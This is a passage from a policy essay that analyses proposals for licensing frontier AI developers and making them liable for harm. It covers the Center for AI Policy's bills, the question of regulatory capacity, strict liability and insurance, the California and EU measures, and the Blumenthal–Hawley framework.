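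A rejected applicant could appeal to a board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Zvi objected that this gives companies several chances to overturn a refusal, when the worse mistake is to approve a dangerous model. Criminal courts give defendants extra protection because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, but in licensing, the priorities are reversed. Jules Robins, a reader who also went through the bill, pointed out that it lets the agency's deputy administrator for public interest legally challenge the agency's head for being too lenient, but feared that confidentiality rules could stop the deputy from acting.

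To check on developers, the agency would track high-performance chips and could require outside audits, limits on computing use, and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The president could declare an emergency for up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize a model's parameters, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier development. Zvi disliked emergency powers but argued that a president facing an imminent disaster would act anyway, so the law should set out how. The Anthropic order, which rested on doubtful export powers, supports this argument.

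Training a model after being refused a permit, defying an emergency order or lying in an application would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. A developer who expected a refusal would therefore risk a shorter sentence by never applying, which seems to be a drafting mistake.

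Some of the fiercest criticism concerned the agency's power to write rules. It could bring urgent rules into force without the usual waiting period. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue it again after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20%. Courts could set aside a stricter definition only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would be safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called the bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. Zvi defended much of the bill but wanted the 20% clause removed. Congress seems unlikely to agree to that clause, because it would weaken Congress's own veto.

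Zvi also asked someone with experience of passing laws in other fields to read the bill. This person thought it was professionally drafted and called it a very good first version, but considered a new agency a serious mistake because it would take so long to set up and would have difficulty with enforcement. IBM made a similar objection. Creating an office inside an existing department, as in the 2026 bills, would address part of this concern.

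### What the 2025 version gave up

The Center for AI Policy (2025) released a narrower bill in April of the following year. It exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training and AI systems with limited applications. Before a developer could get a deployment permit, independent auditors would have to certify its safeguards against catastrophe. A Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more safeguards. The bill kept emergency powers but added compensation for innocent parties.

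At the chip price and efficiency assumed earlier, $1 billion buys about 7×10^26 FLOP, seven times the 2024 threshold for a full licence. The start-up's $139 million run would have needed permits under the first bill but would be exempt under the second. The exemption would also cover more capable models as chips and algorithms improved.

The group had argued in 2023 that officials needed legal authority over any model that might be dangerous. With the billion-dollar exemption, it gives up that position for every model from a smaller developer, including models distilled from a rival's. In return, the agency would deal with a handful of rich companies, which removes most of the fear that applications would swamp it. The greater reliance on auditors also seems to be a concession to doubts about whether a new agency could do the testing itself.

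On its *Model Legislation* page, the Center for AI Policy admitted that the bill was ambitious by the standards of Congress but called it "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. If that bill was the minimum, either the 2024 bill asked for much more than that, or the group had since become more willing to accept risk from smaller developers.

### Four tools and the staff to run them

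In late 2023, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University examined the capacity problem in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They asked whether the technical methods for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing existed, and whether the government could run each one. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-written the proposal for a national model registry in July 2023. The final version of the paper appeared in the George Washington Law Review in December 2024.

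| Tool | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some information may be impossible to collect | Officials need expertise to verify what companies report |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Many filings, evasion, and coordination between agencies |
| Licensing | Standards are hard to write for a model with no fixed use | Expert staff to approve, monitor, renew and revoke licences |
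| Auditing | Experts disagree on how to measure qualities such as fairness | Few trained auditors, who may depend on the companies they audit |

Their main technical objection to licensing was that general-purpose models are hard to test. A good test imitates real use. A crash test works because engineers know how cars crash, but a general-purpose model has no particular use to imitate. Its developer may also update it every few weeks, so officials would have to decide which updates were large enough to need a new licence.

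The FDA shows that the problem is manageable for narrower products. By October 2022 it had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995, and it was experimenting with approving some future updates in advance. It is also slow, with a median review time of 10.1 months for standard drug applications in 2018, about five times the 60 days in the Center for AI Policy's bill.

Guha and colleagues doubted that the government could hire enough people for a licensing agency, because fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government. At least eight agencies already had some authority over AI, and a new super-regulator might take their best staff but know less than those agencies about medicine or finance. Guha and colleagues preferred compulsory or voluntary reports of harmful incidents, which would need fewer staff, and outside audits under public supervision.

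Incident reports are a sensible way to learn about frequent, limited harms, but they offer little protection against a first catastrophe, which is what the safety groups wanted licences to prevent. The staffing objection is much stronger against licensing AI in general than against licensing only the few companies that would still need licences under a billion-dollar exemption. Guha and colleagues countered that small models kept matching large ones, so the number that warranted a licence would grow. The two sides were partly disagreeing about whether dangerous models would remain expensive to build.

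### Higher pay, fees and outside auditors

Proponents of licensing treated the shortage of experts as something to fix. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, repeated the warning from Guha and colleagues that such a shortage could make regulation counterproductive, and called for more technical expertise inside governing institutions. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have let the agency hire faster than usual and pay 150% of the normal base salary for many posts. It would also have barred people who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years from senior posts, and barred senior officials from owning AI shares or lobbying for three years after they left. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but also exclude many of the people who best understand how companies train frontier models.

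The bill also provided for application fees but gave no amounts, and it exempted research, open-source projects and fast-track applications. A fee of $1 million would add less than 1% to the cost of the start-up's run, and 15 such fees a year would bring in $15 million. Fees could therefore pay for a modest staff without deterring serious applicants. They would not help an agency hire people before the first applications arrived, and an agency funded by fees has some reason to please its applicants.

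Outside auditors would reduce the number of experts the government had to employ, but Guha and colleagues collected evidence that audits often go wrong. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, publicised a civil rights audit whose scope it appears to have severely limited. New York City twice delayed enforcing a law on bias audits of hiring software while it worked out what the audits should measure. Health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation, though training and peer review made them more consistent.

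In randomised trials of environmental audits, auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid with public money instead of by the company they inspected. Guha and colleagues suggested pooling the payments to auditors and creating a supervisor like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Yet that board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. AI audits would start from a weaker position, because accountants have had common standards for decades.

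A regulator could charge developers fees and use the money to hire auditors itself. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the regulator would still need enough experts to recognise a poor audit.

### Testing capacity in 2026

The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has an appropriation of $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *AI Framework FAQ* (2026). If each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. The appropriation is about a fifteenth of what the 2024 budget gave the Treasury unit that handles banks' reports, and about a ninth of the cost of the start-up's single training run.

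The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The Act would also establish the centre by statute, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Congress would still have to provide the money, since an authorisation only permits spending.

More money would not immediately produce good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal regulation and found that it covered the override of state laws in far more detail than the methods of measurement or the institutions that would assess models. Policymakers would have to create most of those methods and institutions themselves. Guha and colleagues had identified much the same gap three years earlier, so their technical objection has held up better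 than one might expect after so much progress in AI.

Illinois's law is the first to require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues for making such audits the basis of a federal licence. Government-approved auditors would apply standards set by a neutral technical body. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, federal officials would instead have licensed the auditors.

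The delay until 2028 gives auditors time to recruit and agree on methods, and New York City's experience suggests they will need it. It also gives Congress time to intervene. The Great American AI Act would replace the Illinois law with a federal one, possibly before the first audit is due, though December's three main bills would not.

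## Liability for harm

Courts can make an AI developer pay for harm without a new agency or licence. American tort law, under which people sue for injuries, already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to hurt others or damage their property. The 2023 advocates thought this standard was too lenient on AI companies and asked lawmakers in the United States and Europe to change the rules.

### How a negligence claim would run

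*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a powerful model without checking how people might misuse it. Within months, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of damage. If the worm shut down a factory and the owner sued the company, the owner would have to show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable loss.

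The two sides would first argue about what a careful developer would have done. Courts look at precedent, safety statutes, expert evidence and industry practice, so the owner would have a good case if most rivals tested their models for hacking ability and this company did not. But the owner must also identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that not building the model doesn't count as such a precaution. A company that took every precaution known to the industry could therefore cause a disaster without being liable for it.

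Causation may be even harder to prove. The factory owner may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone which model. If investigators find out, the developer can argue that the criminal would have succeeded without it, or blame another company that had modified the model.

The criminal's involvement also gives the developer a defence. Courts tend to treat misuse by someone else as an intervening cause, which frees the defendant from liability if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies warn publicly about misuse, so they would have trouble calling it unforeseeable. However, some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such lawsuits socially undesirable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could differ over AI in the same way. Arnold (2023) warned in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, that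 courts may also call harm unforeseeable and refuse compensation if it comes from an ability nobody expected a model to have, which would make it hardest to sue over the least understood models.

Even a successful claim is worth only what the defendant can pay, and the criminal probably has very little. Contracts can also push the cost onto smaller companies. In the Future of Life Institute paper *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, Fernandez (2023) compared the terms of service of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five excluded liability for most kinds of damages, and four capped payouts at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Those terms would not bind the factory owner, who never agreed to them, but they could stop a small business that built a product on the model from recovering its own losses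 from the developer.

### What the advocates asked for

In October 2023 the Center for AI Policy asked Congress to establish by law that anyone working on advanced general-purpose AI owes the public a duty of care. Most states decide whether such a duty exists by weighing several factors, with unpredictable results. The group also wanted joint and several liability for tangible harm, so that a victim could recover the whole loss from the developer if a criminal who was also liable had no money. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, to which the group was responding, would have let injured people sue AI companies directly.

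The group's most ambitious request was strict liability for developers whose models cause more than $100 million in tangible damage, such as deaths, injuries or damaged property. It argued that AI changes so fast that a detailed standard of care would be obsolete within a few years. It also thought it fair to assume that a developer whose model did so much damage had been careless.

The first argument is better than the second, since a careful company can be unlucky. But the case for strict liability does not depend on the company being careless. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already makes people pay for injuries from dynamite blasting or a pet tiger even if they took reasonable precautions, because these activities are unusual and remain dangerous. The $100 million threshold is harder to defend. It would require victims of a $90 million accident, but not a $110 million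 one, to prove negligence, and the group did not explain whether several smaller accidents involving one model would be added together to reach the threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's April 2023 recommendations set no minimum loss for liability. They called for developers of general-purpose systems, and of systems likely to perform critical functions, to be strictly liable for harm to people, property, communities and society. Liability for harm to society would be difficult to put into practice, because courts could not easily identify and put a monetary value on the injury caused by, for example, election interference. Developers would be jointly liable with the companies deploying their systems if they had explicitly or implicitly authorised the deployment. This joint liability would not obviously cover a stolen model.

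In November, Fernandez asked the European Union to adopt strict liability for general-purpose systems above 10^23 FLOP. That threshold is a thousandth of the one in the US executive order and low enough to cover GPT-3. Fernandez also wanted a ban on contracts that limit developers' liability. The Center for AI Safety also criticized liability disclaimers, quoting the AI Now Institute's warning that they leave responsibility with companies that lack the resources and access to reduce the risks.

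| Where a claim may fail | Requests that would help | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | Statutory duty of care; strict liability | Proving negligence for losses below $100 million, under the Center for AI Policy's plan |
| Causation | Duties on developers to share information with the companies using their models | Discovering that a criminal used AI, and which model |
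| Misuse by someone else | Joint liability, if a court accepts that the developer contributed | Persuading a court that the misuse was foreseeable |
| A defendant too poor to pay | Joint liability; a ban on disclaimers | Losses larger than all the defendants' assets |

### A company with too little to lose

Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million. But the company cannot pay more than it has, so its expected liability is only 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society, but the company would be spending $50 million to save $10 million in expected liability.

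Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the example already assumes that the company pays as much as it can whenever the harm occurs. Joint liability helps when a richer company shares responsibility, but in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimated that it would raise the largest payable loss less than tenfold.

One solution is to require insurance. If the company had to buy $4 billion of cover, victims could collect up to $5 billion in total. A premium that matched the expected claims would be $40 million. With the company's own expected loss of $10 million, leaving the risk in place would cost $50 million, the same as the precaution. With any more cover, the precaution would be cheaper, as long as the insurer can check that the precaution works and reduces the premium accordingly.

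Weil wanted the required insurance cover to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and to apply to training as well as deployment. A company could then train a model only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. This would be close to a development licence, with an insurer making the decision instead of an official. Liability would still be necessary, because a company that nobody can sue has little to insure against. Weil and Arnold made the case for liability to a California working group in 2025, arguing that insurance alone would probably not make companies bear the costs of their risks.

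Some losses would be too large for any insurer to cover, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil therefore proposed that courts award punitive damages, on top of the victim's compensation, for near misses. If a model caused a limited accident that could have been much worse, the company would also pay for the larger risk it took.

Suppose the flaw behind the 1% risk also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident with $20 million in damage, and that only one of the two accidents can happen. The company expects to pay $10 million of the $100 million in expected harm from the larger accident, which leaves $90 million uncovered. To make up the difference, a court would add $90 million ÷ 0.1, or $900 million, to the compensation for the smaller accident. The company could just about afford the $920 million total. Its expected cost would rise to 0.1 × $920 million + $10 million,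 or $102 million, which equals the expected harm from both accidents.

| Rule | Company's expected cost if it leaves the risk in place | Is the $50 million precaution worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $10 million | No |
| Liability with $4 billion of cover | $50 million | It breaks even |
| Liability with $9 billion of cover | $100 million | Yes |
| Liability with punitive damages for the near miss | $102 million | Yes |

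If the near miss had a probability of 1% instead of 10%, the punitive award would have to be $9 billion, which the company could not pay. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly for dangers that give few warnings. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages only where the same precautions would have reduced both the smaller harm and the larger risk.

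Weil's proposal faces considerable legal obstacles. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing the amount on a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, but legislation cannot override constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 45 times the compensation. Weil could answer that the Court has also allowed juries to consider the harm that a defendant's conduct was likely to cause.

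### Why advocates wanted licences as well

The $10 billion example explains much of the demand for licences. An official could require the $50 million precaution before anyone was hurt, whatever the company's assets. Licences also help with overconfidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that under liability alone, the companies most willing to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. The threat of damages does little to deter executives who are sure nothing will go wrong. Courts can also take years to reach a judgment on a claim.

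Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, though they want both. They expect courts to be harder for industry to influence than a single agency, and better able to adapt to new technology. Weil instead put liability first in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that it deals directly with the central problem, that AI companies impose risks on other people.

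Weil's argument is strong when companies can pay for the harm they cause, because they usually know more about their models than officials do and can look for the cheapest way to make them safe. It is weaker for the catastrophes that most worried the safety groups. In a later post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil conceded that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that give no warning and for races between companies. If one laboratory's breakthrough makes its rivals hurry and one of them causes an accident, a court cannot sensibly hold the first laboratory liable.

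The size of the gap depends on the company. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could cover $10 billion in harm and would have good reason to pay for the precaution, but even it could not cover the harm from a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19.

### Open weights, insurers and internal records

Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to fear strict liability, because they cannot monitor or recall copies of their models. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, an essay on the blog From the New World, objects more broadly that the person who commits a crime is responsible for it, not whoever made the tool.

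Fernandez saw the lack of control as a reason for liability, because a developer who publishes the parameters makes an irreversible decision on everyone's behalf. The criminal would also remain liable under all the 2023 proposals. A developer might reasonably have to pay for a crime it could have prevented cheaply, but it should not have to pay for one that someone could have committed just as easily with a search engine.

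Strict liability would probably stop some open-weight releases, which is the intention for a model that could help start a pandemic. But it would deter a large American company more than a hobbyist with few assets or a foreign developer beyond the reach of American courts, because the company would have much more to lose. Fernandez was open to exemptions for purely academic use, though a university can also publish a dangerous model.

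Insurers may refuse to cover extreme losses, because they price most risks from past claims and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Cristian Trout's paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but it treats catastrophes as a separate problem.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) used nuclear power as a model for AI liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, contribute to an industry pool. In return, the law caps their total liability. Trout wants AI developers to have strict but capped liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, and to be the only parties liable for them.

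A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but it leaves companies with no financial reason to prevent harm above it. In the earlier example, with a cap of $5 billion backed by full insurance, the developer would only break even on the precaution. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because the nuclear industry can spread the cost across many similar reactors, whereas only a few companies build frontier models. Nuclear operators need a licence as well as insurance, so the precedent supports using both.

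Liability could also discourage companies from investigating their own models. Under negligence law, an internal memo that describes a danger can help prove that the company ignored it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability as one solution, because victims would no longer have to prove carelessness. This argument is good only for ordinary compensation, since under Weil's proposal a memo predicting a catastrophe could increase the punitive award after a near miss. Fernandez would have used model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's risks, as evidence of what each company knew when dividing responsibility. A cautious lawyer might then advise writing vaguer ones. Companies would also still have a reason not to keep records showing that a criminal had used their model. Lawmakers would therefore need to require testing and record-keeping even if they adopted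 strict liability.

### California's bill and the turn to disclosure

California came close to adopting special liability rules for frontier AI in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a compute cost of over $100 million, to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, which would have partly answered the complaint about blaming toolmakers.

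The bill kept a negligence standard rather than adopting strict liability. A court would have considered how well the developer had investigated and documented its model's risks, so careful records could have helped its defence. The state attorney general could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for later violations. For the start-up in the earlier examples, whose training run cost $139 million, the limits would have been about $14 million and $42 million. The attorney general could also have acted before anyone was hurt if a violation created an imminent threat to public safety.

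Contracts that moved liability to customers would have been void, and a court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying. Injured people would have kept their existing claims but gained no new right to sue.

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He did not criticise the liability provisions in his veto message, and even called for "severe consequences for bad actors", so the message is poor evidence that liability defeated the bill.

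The legislature nevertheless dropped this approach the following year. A California State Assembly analysis noted that SB 53 sets no particular safety standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Amendments reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It could still help victims indirectly. The published plans show what each company considered reasonable, and a lawyer can compare them to argue that a developer fell below the industry's standard.

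### Europe's withdrawn directive and the American bills

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached a duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. Fernandez thought this was not enough for general-purpose models, because even experts struggle to explain why such a model produced a particular output.

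The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. A revised directive on product liability remains in place. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026, except free, open-source software supplied outside a business. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose factory was shut down by a computer worm would usually have to rely on national negligence law.

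US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, after parents testified about harm to their children from chatbots. In a statement from the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can already sue the manufacturer. PRIA's bill-tracker summary, *AI LEAD Act*, lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could bring claims, and the National Law Review noted that their claims could cover harm from before the bill became law.

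The bill would settle a long-running dispute over whether software counts as a product, and it has no compute threshold or minimum loss. It is better suited to claims from a family harmed by a chatbot than to claims from victims of a pandemic, who would still have to show that the model was a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to count it. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, cosponsored it in March 2026, but by late August it had not had a vote. It will lapse when the current session ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Hashim and colleagues, who compared the main federal proposals as of 4 December 2026, report that the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against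 third parties.

The Future of Life Institute still campaigns for strict liability, but for a narrower set of harms than in 2023. In July 2026 it published a model bill, summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill covers models above 10^26 FLOP that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Victims could sue without proving negligence or a defect. A developer that released a model's parameters would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions. Universities, end users and companies that only deploy a model would be exempt.

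This bill addresses more of the weaknesses in a negligence claim than the Center for AI Policy's request did. It counts losses over a year and prevents developers from using contracts to pass the cost to smaller companies. But the summary doesn't mention compulsory insurance, and without it, the developer with $1 billion in assets would still save money by skipping the $50 million precaution.

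## What the Blumenthal–Hawley framework took up and left out

On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework that was the most prominent licensing proposal from members of Congress that year. It was an outline of about 500 words, not a bill, and listed what a future AI law should contain under five headings: licensing, liability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

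### Registration or a licence

The framework's opening heading calls for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, but in the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, the next sentence only requires companies to "register" with that body. Registration alone would not let officials turn a company down. The requirement would apply to companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

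The rest of the paragraph suggests a licence, since it mentions companies "seeking licenses" and would make licences conditional on programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of adverse incidents. Blumenthal also spoke of "license requirements" when announcing the framework, according to *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023). WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) took the senators to mean that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4. The senators probably saw registration as a step in applying for a licence.

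The framework does not make clear what a company would need a licence to do. It covers companies "developing" models, which suggests a licence to train, but the only tests it mentions come before deployment. Daniel Colson, who headed an AI policy group, welcomed "licensing requirements for training and deployment", as quoted in The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*. That is a reasonable guess at what the senators wanted, but the text does not distinguish between training and deployment.

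The licence conditions also concern a company's procedures more than its models. Suppose the start-up from the earlier examples registers and sets up a good testing programme, and its tests find that its assistant for scientists can predict which pathogens would evade vaccines. Under the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues, that result would determine how the start-up could release the model. The framework doesn't specify whether officials could refuse release, which a bill would have had to settle. Under the framework as written, the start-up might keep its licence by testing diligently, whatever the tests found.

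Licensing models by their use creates different problems. An ordinary image model might need no licence until a police force used it to identify suspects, and its developer might not know about that use. The oversight body would also have to assess both airport face scanners and the largest language models, which would take more staff and wider expertise than licensing a few frontier developers.

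The body would also audit licence applicants, monitor technical developments and report on economic effects such as job losses. Its staff would follow strong conflict-of-interest rules. Read literally, the power to audit "companies seeking licenses" would end once a company had its licence, which the senators almost certainly did not intend. They also wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules, so that there would have been a second enforcer if the federal body was short of staff.

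### Lawsuits, exports, public records and children

Under the framework, the oversight body could take action against AI companies whose systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other "cognizable harms", meaning harms that a court will recognise. Victims could also sue under the new law themselves, through a private right of action. The senators did not specify whether victims would have to prove carelessness. The factory owner in the earlier computer worm example would therefore have gained a right to sue, but might still have had to prove much the same things as in a negligence claim.

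The senators also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over content their users post, does not cover AI. A chatbot composes its own answers, so this immunity arguably never applied to it, but a company could have spent years arguing the point in court. Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a separate bill in June 2023 that would remove the immunity in civil and criminal cases involving generative AI, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*. The bill would take away one defence, but victims would still have to show that the developer was responsible.

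The senators wanted to ban some harms outright, naming sexual deepfakes made of real people without their consent, AI-generated child abuse material, and election interference.

On national security, the framework calls for export controls and sanctions to limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries, and countries that commit gross human rights violations. Controls on the models themselves would have gone further than the existing restrictions on chips. They would also be hard to reconcile with open-weight releases, since publishing a model's parameters makes them available in every country. The framework does not mention open-weight models, although the senators had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak earlier that year.

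Developers would have to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Companies would have to label deepfakes and tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. The oversight body would publish a database of models and significant incidents, whereas Hadfield and colleagues had proposed a confidential register. The body could have kept sensitive details in its licensing files instead of the database, but the framework has no rule on what to withhold.

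The framework would require companies that use AI for important decisions to install "safety brakes", such as a notice that AI is making the decision and a right to have a person review it. It would give consumers control over how AI systems use their personal data. It also calls for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but does not describe them.

### Compared with the advocates' designs

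| Element | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Safety advocates' designs of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of general-purpose models | Yes, at about GPT-4's level | Yes, though Anderljung and colleagues would have waited |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes, with significant incidents made public | Anderljung and colleagues suggested checking developers' incident records |
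| Developer liability | Yes, with a private right of action | Yes, in several designs |
| Compute threshold | No | Yes, though usually without a figure |
| Chip register | No | Yes, from the Center for AI Policy |
| Strict liability | No | Yes, from the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute |
| Separate licences to train and to release | No | Yes, from Anderljung and colleagues |
| Facial recognition | Yes | Not a main concern |
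| Deepfakes | Bans on some, labels on others | Watermarking, in the pause letter |
| Children | Strict limits | Not a main concern |
| Consumer notice and human review | Yes | Not a main concern |

The proposals that the framework shares with the safety groups were the ones with the widest support. OpenAI and Microsoft also wanted licences, and few people who favoured any regulation opposed testing. Most of what the framework left out was distinctive to the safety groups, including compute thresholds and chip registers, which are ways to find a dangerous model before anyone uses it. Much of the framework concerns what happens once people use AI or encounter its output.

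Senators leave details such as a compute threshold or the difference between two types of licence for the bill, so their omission from the framework is weak evidence of the senators' views. Strict liability would have taken only two words to include, and a chip register one more line. Their absence is better evidence that the senators either did not want these measures or had not considered them.

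Facial recognition, deepfakes and children's safety were familiar subjects for legislators who had spent years on privacy and social media. The Kansas City Star's *Josh Hawley’s solution to concerns about artificial intelligence?* (2023) found that Hawley's usual answer to technology companies since he entered the Senate in 2019 had been to let people sue them. The framework's private right of action can therefore be explained without the influence of AI safety advocates.

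### Where the ideas could have come from

Hawley had published five principles on 7 June, three months before the framework. His office presented them mainly as a way to protect Americans' privacy in *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023). Axios' *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat* (2023) listed them as a right to sue over harm from AI models, fines for collecting sensitive personal data without consent, limits on offering AI to children, a ban on AI-related trade with China, and licences for companies that create generative models. The framework covered all five subjects, although the senators softened some of the measures. Fox News reported that Hawley told Axios at the time to expect "significant, bipartisan action from the two of us soon".

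Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published on 25 May 2023, endorsed Altman's call the previous week for a licensing regime and proposed a new regulator to run it. Developers would need a licence to develop or deploy a highly capable model, and would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks and test the model extensively before release. A compute threshold would determine which models were covered until governments could define a threshold based on capabilities. The data centres that ran these models would also need licences.

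| Date in 2023 | Possible source | What returned in the framework | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Future of Life Institute, *Policymaking in the Pause* | Audits, liability | Conditions on access to compute, strict liability |
| 16 May | Altman's testimony to the senators' subcommittee | A licensing agency, audits | An international regulator |
| 25 May | Microsoft's plan | Licences, a new regulator, testing before release, the phrase "safety brakes" | Compute threshold, licensed data centres |
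| 7 June | Hawley's principles | Licences, right to sue, limits for children, data protection, export limits | Ban on imports of Chinese AI technology |
| June | CSET's testimony to a House committee | The idea of a body to license AI | – |
| July | Anderljung and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation* | Licences, testing before release | Separate licences, waiting for evidence of danger |

The July paper cannot have given Hawley the idea of licensing, because he had already asked for it in June. The Future of Life Institute's April brief came before that, but it recommended certification instead of licences. CSET's director testified after OpenAI and Microsoft had both called for licences, and to a committee on which neither Blumenthal nor Hawley sat.

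CSET described its contribution fairly modestly, without claiming to have helped write the framework. It recalled the director's testimony, pointed to its work on AI incidents and semiconductor supply chains, and hoped that its research would continue "to inform policy proposals like the Blumenthal/Hawley framework".

The framework's clearest verbal link is to Microsoft, which also used the phrase "safety brakes". In the company's plan, a safety brake is a way to disengage or shut down an AI system that controls something like a power grid. The senators may well have borrowed the phrase, but they used it for a notice to consumers and a human review, and did not adopt Microsoft's engineering requirement. Four days after the framework came out, Microsoft's president told the subcommittee that the senators had recognised the need for safety brakes, and then described the company's version (Smith,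 2023, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*).

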